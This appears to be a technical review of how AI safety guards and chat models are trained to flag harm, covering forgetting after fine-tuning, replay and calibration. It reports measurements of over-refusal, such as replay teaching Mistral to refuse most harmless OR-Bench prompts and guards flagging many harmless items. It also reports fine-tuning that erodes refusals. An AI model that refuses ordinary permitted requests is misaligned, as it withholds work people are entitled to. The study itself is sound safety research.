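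The fixed sentence produced no gain even though it was as long as an average reason, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Reasons taken from different prompts still produced about half of it. The model memorised the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then had almost nothing more to learn from it. It could never fully predict the mismatched reasons, so they kept adding to the loss throughout training. Some of the benefit may come from the weight updates this loss continued to cause, and the rest from the information a matching reason contains about its prompt.

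The result is also relevant to the worry that the other tokens in a long output outweigh a one-token verdict in training. Accuracy went up even though the verdict was one of about 37 tokens in the long target, compared with one of two in the short target. This doesn't show that ordinary replies would also leave accuracy intact, because the imbalance was much milder than 400 response tokens to one verdict, and the text was about the same judgement as the verdict.

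Two findings make the 4.0-point gain less impressive. When Alderete and colleagues halved the learning rate for the verdict-only model, its accuracy rose by 1.67 points. They did not try the lower rate on the model trained with reasons. If that model gained nothing from the change, the benefit of the reasons would shrink to about 2.3 points. And when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the reasons added only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 2.5. The most accurate model in the study, at 84.6%, was an encoder with a classification head, a network that reads the whole text at once and could not generate text.

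All the trained models did badly at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful, flagging between 27% and 66% of the harmless ones. Ministral, given only an instruction to act as a guard, flagged 2–3% of those and caught at least 93% of the harmful prompts in the same test. The trained models with classification heads also ranked prompts less accurately than Ministral, so changing their thresholds would not have let them match it.

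Ministral, an ordinary instruction-following model, was the better guard on unfamiliar prompts, even though it had no training in this flagging task. Its training to respond to users may explain this, but the model is also about twenty times larger, comes from another model family and may have seen the test prompts before.

A reason describes the request and always agrees with the label, whereas a reply to a user has to carry out a harmless request or decline a harmful one. Alderete and colleagues did not ask their models to answer any of the prompts, so their experiment does not measure how well the models respond. It does support the idea that writing about harm can improve flagging, at least in a small model with an adapter.

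Guards can also learn from a text task that doesn't require them to write responses. O' Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, trained a small classifier called MultiTaskGuard to judge prompts and to fill in words hidden from them. An added loss term kept its predictions steady when the input changed slightly. MultiTaskGuard outperformed the team's guards trained on a single policy (a description of what users may and may not ask for). But the team had also pretrained MultiTaskGuard on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage came from the additional data, the variety of policies or the word-filling task.

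### Several labelling tasks in one guard

*WildGuard* (2024) compares joint training with separate training, which the chat-model studies do not do, but it covers only labelling tasks. The paper describes a guard model, built on Mistral 7B, that labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The model's developers trained one model on all three tasks and three models on one task each, drawing on the same training set, and compared their F1 scores on nine measures.

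The joint model was ahead on seven measures and behind on two. It trailed by 0.3 points in detecting harmful prompts on the developers' own test set, and by 0.5 in recognising refusals in replies to XSTest prompts. The paper mentions only the second shortfall. Six of the seven leads were between 0.1 and 1.5 points. The paper reports one score per model and no spread over random seeds, so differences of that size could easily be noise.

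The remaining lead was much larger. On public tests of harmful replies, the joint model scored 82.4 and the single-task model 76.4. In another experiment in the same paper, the developers removed about 9,500 prompts written by human annotators from the joint model's training data, and its score on these tests also fell to 76.4. This suggests that the 6-point lead came from those prompts. They had no replies attached, so a model trained only to judge replies presumably could not use them. The joint model could learn from them what harmful subjects look like and apply that to replies.

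This is a plausible case of positive transfer, and it is useful because labelled prompts are often easier to find than labelled replies. The transfer depends on the tasks needing the same knowledge and producing the same kind of output. Recognising a refusal is very different from writing one at the right moment, and *WildGuard* does not test whether its model can hold a conversation.

### Which studies had a matched control

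The table shows how close each study came to a full test of negative transfer, which requires matched single-task models for both flagging and responding. *WildGuard* and the study by Alderete and colleagues had matched controls for flagging, but neither trained its models to answer users.

| Study | What it varied | Skills it measured | Matched single-task control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Whether flagging labels could change the language model's weights | Safety of replies, ordinary conversation | Partial for responding, none for flagging |
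| Xhonneux and colleagues | Position of the flag, type of safety training | Refusals and flags counted together, general ability | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Flagging practice before learning to tag answers | Success of attacks on the whole system, over-refusal, general ability | None |
| Kwon and colleagues | Model or guard used | Flagging, quality of replies to harmful questions | None in the main comparisons |
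| Alderete and colleagues | Sentence written after the verdict, adapter or full training | Flagging | Yes, for flagging with and without a reason |
| O' Neill and colleagues | One policy or many, with extra pretraining | Flagging | Single-policy guards without the extra pretraining |
| *WildGuard* | One labelling task or three | Flagging prompts and replies, recognising refusals | Yes, for each labelling task |

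## What later fine-tuning does to a guard or a responder

Joint training uses both kinds of data throughout the run. Many developers train in stages instead. A company might teach a finished guard to answer customers, or teach a finished chat model to flag harm. The second stage can make the model worse at what it learned in the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

### Why nothing protects the earlier skill

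Suppose a guard has learned to flag harm and its developer now trains it only on responses. The first-order change in the flagging loss then lacks the term −η ‖g_flag‖², the progress that flagging data would have made, and only the effect of the responding data is left:

ΔL_flag ≈ −η ⟨g_respond, g_flag⟩.

In joint training, damage to flagging usually makes g_flag larger, so the next update counteracts the damage more strongly, whereas in sequential training the damage doesn't affect the update.

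A model can forget a skill even if some setting of its weights would serve both skills perfectly. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and the losses

L_flag = a²/2,

L_respond = (a + b − 2)²/2.

Suppose training on flagging leaves both weights, a and b, at 0. The responding loss depends only on their sum, so training on responding then raises them equally and stops at a = 1, b = 1, where the flagging loss has risen from 0 to 0.5. Joint training from the same start ends at a = 0, b = 2, where both losses are zero. So if a guard flags worse after a second stage of training, the two skills don't necessarily conflict, and joint training might not harm either one.

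Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, describe the loss of refusals in chat models this way. They treat safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the customer's loss, and the safety loss is free to rise. One remedy they adapt is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds the penalty

Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i^safe)².

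Here θ_i^safe is the value of weight i before the new training, and F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. In the two-weight example, F would be 1 for a and 0 for b, and the penalty would steer training to a = 0, b = 2 without any flagging data.

### Three guards after ordinary instruction tuning

The most dramatic report of forgetting in guards comes from Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They trained adapters on Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 2B, each with three passes through 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keyword matching to sort the outputs into refusals, compliance and ambiguous text.

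They also measured how well the activations in the last layer separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The simplest measure is the distance between the two classes' average activations, μ_harm and μ_safe. The Fisher score divides that distance by the spread of the classes:

Fisher score = ‖μ_harm − μ_safe‖ / (σ_harm + σ_safe).

If the averages are 10 apart and each class has a spread of 5, the score is 1. Halving all the activations would halve both the distance and the spreads, so the score would stay at 1. A third measure, CKA (centred kernel alignment), compares which prompts the model represents as similar before and after fine-tuning, and equals 1 if that pattern has not changed.

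| Guard | Version | Refusals | Ambiguous | Distance | Fisher score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85% | 15% | 12.19 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Granite Guardian | Fine-tuned | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian | Fine-tuned with penalty | 75% | 20% | 11.36 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 5% | 90% | 12.34 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fine-tuned | 15% | 75% | 9.97 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
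| Llama Guard 3 | Fine-tuned with penalty | 25% | 65% | 11.25 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 65% | 11.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | Fine-tuned | 5% | 90% | 7.94 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | Fine-tuned with penalty | 20% | 80% | 8.64 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

After fine-tuning, WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, yet its Fisher score, which measures the distance between classes relative to their spread, rose slightly. The distance fell by 28%, but the spread fell by about as much. Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupted the step that turns WildGuard's representation of harm into a decision.

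Hossain and colleagues interpret Granite Guardian's zeros as meaning that the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts was completely destroyed. They attribute this to the guard packing its safety knowledge into a few directions, which they say makes it efficient but easy to break. But a distance of 0.00 means that the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were identical to two decimal places, which would be strange after a short adapter run on ordinary text. The cosine similarity between the new and original activations was also 0.00. A numerical fault that set every activation to zero would produce all of these figures, and probably gibberish as output too. They don't report checking for such a fault or repeating the run.

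### Refusals are the wrong outcome for a guard

A keyword search for refusals will usually find none in a guard's verdict. This is why the unmodified Llama Guard 3 scored one refusal and 18 ambiguous outputs out of 20, although nothing was wrong with it. After fine-tuning it scored three refusals, so by this measure the training improved it. Hossain and colleagues treat a high ambiguous rate as a sign of collapse, but by that standard Llama Guard had nearly collapsed before fine-tuning.

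They never tested whether the verdicts were right. They report no accuracy, F1 or AUROC on labelled prompts, and no false-alarm rate on harmless ones. They also gave WildGuard harmful prompts from four public benchmarks and had Llama Guard 3 judge the outputs. The share judged harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. This again measures what WildGuard writes when used as a chat model.

The study therefore shows that a little instruction tuning can change how guards reply to harmful prompts, but not that they lost the ability to flag them. A guard that has learned Alpaca's style might start answering a prompt given without its usual guard instruction, yet still write "unsafe" when that instruction is included. A researcher could test this by giving each guard the instruction before and after fine-tuning, reading the probability of the verdict token, and comparing AUROC on matched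 harmful and harmless prompts.

Martin and Roger came closer to such a test when they trained on verdicts first and ordinary instructions afterwards, and the skill at flagging harm largely survived. But Qwen3 models had written the responses to those instructions themselves. Alpaca's answers came from an older OpenAI model and would have pulled the guards further from their starting point.

### Holding the activations in place

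Hossain and colleagues' remedy, Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularization, applies the idea behind EWC to activations instead of weights. They run a set of harmful and harmless prompts through the original guard. At several layers they find the 32 directions that capture most of the variation in the activations, with extra weight on the difference between the two classes. Fine-tuning then minimises

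L_task + λ_t Σ_ℓ ‖F̂_ℓ ⊙ U_ℓ (h_ℓ − h_ℓ⁰)‖²,

averaged over the same prompts. Here h_ℓ⁰ and h_ℓ are the activations at layer ℓ before and during fine-tuning, U_ℓ projects their difference onto the 32 directions, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry by the weights F̂_ℓ. The activations are free to move in every other direction.

Each weight in F̂_ℓ is the average squared activation along its direction, rescaled so that the weights average 1. Hossain and colleagues describe this as an approximation to Fisher information. Fisher information is computed from gradients and measures how sensitive the model's predictions are. These weights measure only the size of the activations, so a direction can have a large weight but little effect on the verdict.

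The method adjusts the strength of the penalty, λ, according to how much the gradients of the task loss and the penalty conflict. Every 20 steps it computes the cosine s between the two gradients, multiplies λ by 1 − s/2 to get a target, and moves λ 5% of the way there. If λ starts at 0.1 and the gradients are exactly opposed, the target is 0.15 and the new λ is 0.1025. Three passes through 2,000 examples in batches of 32 take about 190 steps, so λ changes only nine times and can't rise above about 0.125. With so little change, a fixed λ would probably have done about as well.

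With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, close to its original 17. If the unprotected run failed numerically, part of that recovery is the difference between a failed run and a working one. Hossain and colleagues also don't say whether the 20 test prompts were among the 38 distinct harmful prompts used to compute the penalty. WildGuard recovered less, refusing four prompts compared with seven originally, although only 3.6% of its outputs on the public benchmarks were judged harmful, a smaller share than before any fine-tuning.

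### Guards retested on their verdicts

Studies that update a guard for new threats do measure its verdicts, and they find little forgetting. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) built a guard on GPT-2 with 137 million parameters and updated an adapter whenever new kinds of jailbreak appeared. After the last update, the guard's median F1 on its original kind of prompt was 85%, and the score had varied by only about 0.4% over the updates.

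*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter guard at the security company Sangfor through six updates. The first update taught it to catch harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. Its F1 on those requests was 96.7% after the first update and 96.2% after the sixth. Over the six updates, its F1 on six general benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points.

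Ming and colleagues, though, avoided sequential training by going back to the base model at each update and training it on all the data retained so far, including the old examples. They had no version trained without the old data, so we can't tell how much the guard would forget without it. In both studies, the new task was also more flagging with the same output format, so neither guard had to learn to respond.

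### Harmless data that weakens refusal

The evidence for forgetting in chat models is much stronger. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data sets such as Alpaca could weaken a model's refusals (cited in Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*).

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless data sets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. After 200 steps on Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B answered a request for help robbing a bank with advice to research the bank's security, while a version trained for 200 steps on school mathematics still refused.

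Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusal the most. Alpaca weakened it in all 21 adapter runs on the seven main models, and Dolly, a similar collection, did so in 18. Fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions mostly had little effect on refusal, although mathematics raised harmful compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. Even runs that differed only in their random seed had results that differed by as much as 26 points.

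Cao and colleagues also tested whether these models still recognised harm. They trained probes on each original model and applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size where refusal had weakened, and 87% where it had not. (The near-perfect scores partly reflect the choice of prompts. On requests from other sources the probes were weaker to begin with, and in the models with weakened refusal they kept 84% of their separation at the request.)

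This is good news for an operator who flags with a probe on the request, since the flag can still work after a second stage of training ruins the responses. A model starts writing a verdict at the end of the prompt, where the signal shrank, but even there AUROC never fell below 0.981. That makes Granite Guardian's complete loss of separation look even more anomalous.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for the individual training examples that make a model less safe. It scores each example by how far its answer shifts a model's activations along a direction from refusing to complying. The original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 12.8% of the prompts in one benchmark. That rate rose to 36.8% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples and to 63.8% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, but fell to 1.5% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The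 last model might refuse more requests of every kind, which the rate of harmful answers alone can't rule out. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to be the riskiest. Training on the examples that Llama Guard 3 rated most unsafe raised the rate to only 43.8%, so screening for harmful content misses many of the examples that make a model less safe.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that training examples with large gradients damage a model's safety more than those with moderate gradients, and that leaving them out preserves more of it. Hsiung and colleagues suspected that safety suffers more when the new data resembles the data that originally taught the model to refuse. With 5,000 safety examples, Llama 2 7B had a harmfulness score of 44.7% after fine-tuning on Alpaca if those examples resembled Alpaca,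 and 39.7% if they didn't. But with only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worst. Using the full set of about 7,700 gave 32.3%, so the amount of safety data seems to have mattered more than its similarity to the new data.

### When learning to label damages writing

In the opposite order, a model that can write is trained to classify, and it can start giving classification labels as answers to other tasks. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) call this format specialization in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model, to answer "True" or "False" according to whether one sentence follows from another. Then they gave it trivia questions, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". Accuracy on the questions fell from 17.6% to 0.2%,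 and scores on translation and summarization fell to zero.

The model learned the format before it learned the task. To show this, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels, so the model could still learn the format from the training data but not how the labels related to the sentences. At the start of training, the gradient from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient from the real data. After 400 steps, the cosine similarity between the two gradients had dropped to about 0.2.

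Their remedy, ProMoT, uses a soft prompt to learn the format so that the model's weights don't have to. They first freeze the model and train only the soft prompt, a short list of artificial token embeddings placed before the input. They then freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it attached, removing it for other tasks. The model scored 92.8% on the True/False task, against 92.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, and its trivia accuracy stayed at 17.6%. A developer could train a guard's verdict format this way and remove the soft prompt whenever the model has to respond.

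Joint training helped only partly. When Wang and colleagues mixed the True/False task with English–French translation, the model did well on both and kept most of its trivia accuracy (15.8%), but its score on one summarization test fell from 6.4 to 0.4. Mixing in some responding data may therefore protect only the kinds of writing in that data.

mT5 had no training in following instructions, and newer chat models seem less fragile. The Qwen3 model that Martin and Roger trained to flag cyberattacks, for example, still followed other instructions well. Learning to label can have subtler effects, however. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2024), Llama 7B learned to classify toxic comments, and the average toxicity of the text it generated rose from 0.315 to 0.344. An added penalty on toxic output prevented the rise at almost no cost to classification. One of the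 training methods in that study had the model predict the comments as well as their labels, which teaches it to write toxic text directly. Anyone training a chat model to flag can avoid this by computing the loss on the verdict alone.

### Replaying old data

The obvious protection against forgetting is replay, mixing some old examples into the new training data. Hsiung and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the harmfulness score from 3.3% to 32.3%. When they added safety examples equal to 3% of the Alpaca data, the score rose to 21.7%, so replay prevented only part of the increase.

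The training target used for replayed examples matters as much as including them. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another. At each stage they added 500 replay examples to 5,000 new ones. Of the 500, 350 paired a harmful prompt with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking prompt with a helpful answer. One version of replay trained the model on these responses, and another trained it to match the original model's logits, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities, on the same text. The table shows refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest and the more difficult OR-Bench-Hard, averaged over three task orders.

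| Model | Training | Harmful prompts answered | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral | No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | Replayed answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | Matched logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | Original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama | No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
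| Llama | Replayed answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama | Matched logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Without replay, both models answered more requests of every kind. Llama became much less safe, but it also stopped refusing most of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Mistral answered half of the harmful prompts before any fine-tuning and almost none after training on the replayed answers, so replay did much more than prevent forgetting. It taught Mistral a stricter policy, which the model also applied to harmless prompts. A replay set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts lowered Mistral's OR-Bench refusals by 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, but raised its compliance with harmful prompts by one to six points. Scores on the three new tasks were similar with and without replay.

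Matching logits kept both models close to their original behavior, including their faults. Alssum and colleagues also found that logit matching preserved safety better than EWC and the other methods they tried. Because it works without gradient projection, it strengthens the suspicion that SafeGrad's low over-refusal in *Lost in Refusal* comes from its similar KL loss rather than its projection.

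These replay experiments all protect refusals. To protect flagging in a guard that is learning to respond, a developer could store labelled prompts with just two numbers each, the original guard's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", and penalise any change in those probabilities. This would also preserve the guard's mistakes, so a developer who wanted better flagging would have to train on the correct labels too, and then check for the same overshoot seen in Mistral's refusals.

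## Calibration and decision thresholds in guards that generate text

Training a guard to respond may change the probabilities it gives to "safe" and "unsafe". If all its scores have dropped by the same amount, the guard needs only a new decision threshold, but if its scores no longer separate harmful items from harmless ones, it needs retraining. Accuracy or F1 alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

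### From two logits to a probability

At the position of the verdict token, a guard gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. Call the logits of the two verdict words z_unsafe and z_safe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, ignore all the other tokens and rescale:

P(unsafe) = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_unsafe + e^z_safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = z_unsafe − z_safe.

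The difference s between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits is the log-odds of "unsafe". Logits of 3 and 1 give s = 2, which is an 88% probability of "unsafe". A threshold of 50% corresponds to s = 0.

If a model also responds, this rescaling could hide how rarely it would write a verdict. Suppose that at the verdict position the model gives a probability of 2% to "unsafe", 1% to "safe", and nearly all the rest to "I", the first word of a refusal. P(unsafe) is then 67%, although the two verdict words have a total probability of only 3%. Recording that total as well would reveal the problem.

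Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a guard's confidence is from its accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of whichever label the guard chose, so with two labels it is at least 50%. To compute ECE, researchers sort the N verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. It gives 60 of them with 95% confidence and gets 51 right (85%), and gives the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right (70%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0% = 6%.

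Calibrated probabilities let an operator choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful item is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the operator should flag anything with a probability of harm above 1/11, or about 9%. The rule fails if 30% of the items that the guard scores at 9% are harmful.

### Shifted scores, overconfidence and worse ranking

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and a guard's log-odds are normally distributed within each group. The mean is +2 for harmful items and −2 for harmless ones, and the standard deviation is 2 for both. At a threshold of 0, the guard flags 84.1% of the harmful items and 15.9% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.92.

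This guard is also perfectly calibrated. For an item with score s, the true log-odds of harm are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

[(s + 2)² − (s − 2)²] / (2 × 2²) = 8s / 8 = s.

The table shows what happens when training changes the scores in one way at a time, with the threshold still at 0.

| Change to the scores | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
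| None | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.92 | 0% |
| Uniform shift (2 subtracted from every score) | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.92 | 12.0% |
| Overconfidence (every score doubled) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.92 | 7.5% |
| Worse ranking (means moved to +1 and −1) | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.76 | 10.5% |

After the uniform shift, the guard misses 500 of every 1,000 harmful items instead of 159, but AUROC stays the same. ECE changes, but it doesn't show why. The shifted guard is underconfident when it flags an item and overconfident when it passes one. ECE puts both kinds of verdict in the same bins, so the errors partly cancel and the remainder looks like ordinary overconfidence. The average P(unsafe) is more informative because it falls to 28%, although half the items are harmful.

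Moving a guard's threshold can greatly change its test scores, even with the same weights. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0. A joint model could therefore score 14 points of F1 above or below a flag-only model just because their thresholds differ.

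### What temperature and bias can repair

The simplest corrections leave the model alone and adjust its scores afterwards:

s_new = s / T + b.

The temperature T stretches or shrinks the scores, and the bias b moves them all by the same amount. Temperature scaling uses only T, which a developer fits on labelled examples. Dividing the scores by a positive T changes neither their signs nor their order, so every verdict at a 50% threshold stays the same.

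In the worked example, setting T = 2 restores the original scores of the guard whose scores were doubled. No temperature helps the shifted guard, which still flags 50.0% of harmful items and 2.3% of harmless ones. Adding a bias of +2 restores its original flag rates, as would moving the threshold from 0 to −2.

Neither correction restores a guard's lost ability to rank harmful items above harmless ones. The operator would have to lower the threshold to −1 for the guard with means of +1 and −1 to flag 84.1% of harmful items again, and it would then flag half of the harmless items. T = 2 would still calibrate this guard perfectly, because its true log-odds are s/2. A low ECE after correction is therefore not evidence that a guard ranks items as well as it did before.

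The right bias also depends on how common harmful content is. If 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, a guard calibrated on a balanced test set needs a bias of ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9. A score of +2, which meant an 88% chance of harm on the test set, then means a 0.7% chance. Calibration on a balanced benchmark doesn't carry over to a service where harm is rare, even if training has done no damage.

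### How well guards are calibrated

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard on prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 classified most prompts in one set with over 90% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified.

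Calibration was also poor on prompts that attackers had rewritten as jailbreaks. WildGuard's F1 on them was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, overconfidence can't be the main reason. An F1 that high means at least 86.6% of the verdicts were right, and since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can contribute at most 13.4 points. The rest must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. A temperature above 1, the usual remedy for overconfident guards, would increase that part of the error.

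The guards' calibration varied with the model that had written the reply. Under jailbreak attacks, the original Llama Guard had an expected calibration error of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar, another chat model. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's replies generalise poorly to other models' replies. This would also be a problem for a model that flags its own replies, because learning to respond changes them. Its calibration could get worse even if it judged any fixed set of texts exactly as before.

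Liu and colleagues then tried correcting the scores. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest and used it on all the benchmarks. This lowered average ECE on replies for eight of the nine guards, but by 3.3 points at most. For prompts, contextual calibration gave a lower average ECE than temperature scaling in four of the six guards that could judge them. Contextual calibration corrects for bias without labelled data by running the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and subtracting the resulting log-odds from every score.

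This correction can make calibration worse when a guard's bias on blank input differs from its bias on real prompts, as evidently happened with WildGuard. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction added about 5.3 to every score. ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, as one would expect if the guard now flagged nearly everything.

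In a larger comparison, Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested chat models and dedicated guards on the same set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo still had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models that Hu ranked, at 12.7%, so a guard can have a low ECE and miss more than half of the harmful items. Computing ECE separately for each true label shows whether a model tends to over-flag or under-flag. Llama's ECE was 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones.

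Hu fitted one temperature per model, which cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Llama needed a temperature of 9.0, which turns a stated confidence of 99% into about 62%. The lower figure is reasonable for a model that was right only 54% of the time, but the model still flagged 85% of the harmless items. The improvements were much larger than those Liu and colleagues found in 2024, probably because Hu fitted each temperature on one half of a mixture and tested it on the other, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one benchmark and applied it to all the others.

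Excluding benchmarks that overlapped with their training data, the dedicated guards were better calibrated than the chat models, with an average ECE of 13% against 20.5%. They also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, a Google guard, missed 50.2%. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of the error reversed in four of twelve tests, all with Gemma 2 9B or OLMo 2 7B. A comparison between a joint model and a flag-only model should therefore use the same verdict words in the same order.

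### Reasoning before the verdict

A model that both flags harm and responds may write out its reasoning before doing either. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects flagging. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on texts paired with reasoning and a safety label, then had it give its verdict either after writing out its reasoning or without any.

Reasoning raised the model's accuracy. At the default threshold, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe items but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a stricter threshold that allowed only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% of unsafe items, compared with 40.0% when it gave its verdict directly.

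To find out why, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". In one example, the probability for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99%. The average probability across all false positives also rose steadily during the reasoning. The final scores clustered near 0 and 1, whereas many scores for direct verdicts fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

The operator can set the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999, so extreme scores alone don't reduce recall. Recall falls because the wrongly flagged items are mixed in with the harmful ones among the highest scores. Reasoning made the ranking worse at the very top, even though it generally improved AUROC, which measures the ranking overall. Adjusting temperature and bias can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

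Fine-tuning seems to have created most of the gap in this model. It lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 15.7 points with reasoning and raised it by 8.2 points without. Before fine-tuning, recall would have been about 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. Training on examples with written reasoning evidently didn't stop the model from giving useful direct verdicts. But the paper reports no version trained on the labels alone, so it's unclear whether the reasoning data helped or hurt those verdicts.

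The gap also appeared in models without this fine-tuning. QwQ-32B, which reasons by default, caught 16.8% of unsafe items at 1% false positives with reasoning and 30.6% with reasoning turned off. When asked to state its confidence as a number, it did worse, catching 15.5% and 10.0% respectively. On several data sets, it caught nothing with this method at the same false positive rate.

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, an instruction to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain, raised QwQ's recall with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct verdicts were still better overall. The second was to average the scores produced with and without reasoning. They tested this on a different task, detecting answers that the source documents don't support. On one set of questions about COVID-19, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the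 average. So reasoning doesn't always hurt, and on that set the model made few false positives to begin with.

One of Hu's results is more favourable to reasoning. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged 16.5% of harmless items and missed 20.8% of harmful ones when it reasoned first. Its ECE was 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the ordinary chat version. This is consistent with the results at 1% false positives, because a model can be better balanced at its default threshold and still give a few harmless items its highest harm scores. The two versions differ in both training and use of reasoning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

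A joint model that reasons could give the operator one score from before its reasoning and another from after it. Reading the early score takes only one extra verdict token. Alderete and colleagues' guards avoid the problem altogether by giving the verdict before the reason.

### How learning to respond could change the scores

Probes provide the best evidence that response training can move a harm score. Cao and colleagues set each probe's threshold on the original chat model and kept that threshold after harmless fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned versions that refused less, the probe at the end of the prompt missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that threshold, although it still ranked nearly all of them above the harmless ones. The probe at the last token of the request missed at most 3%.

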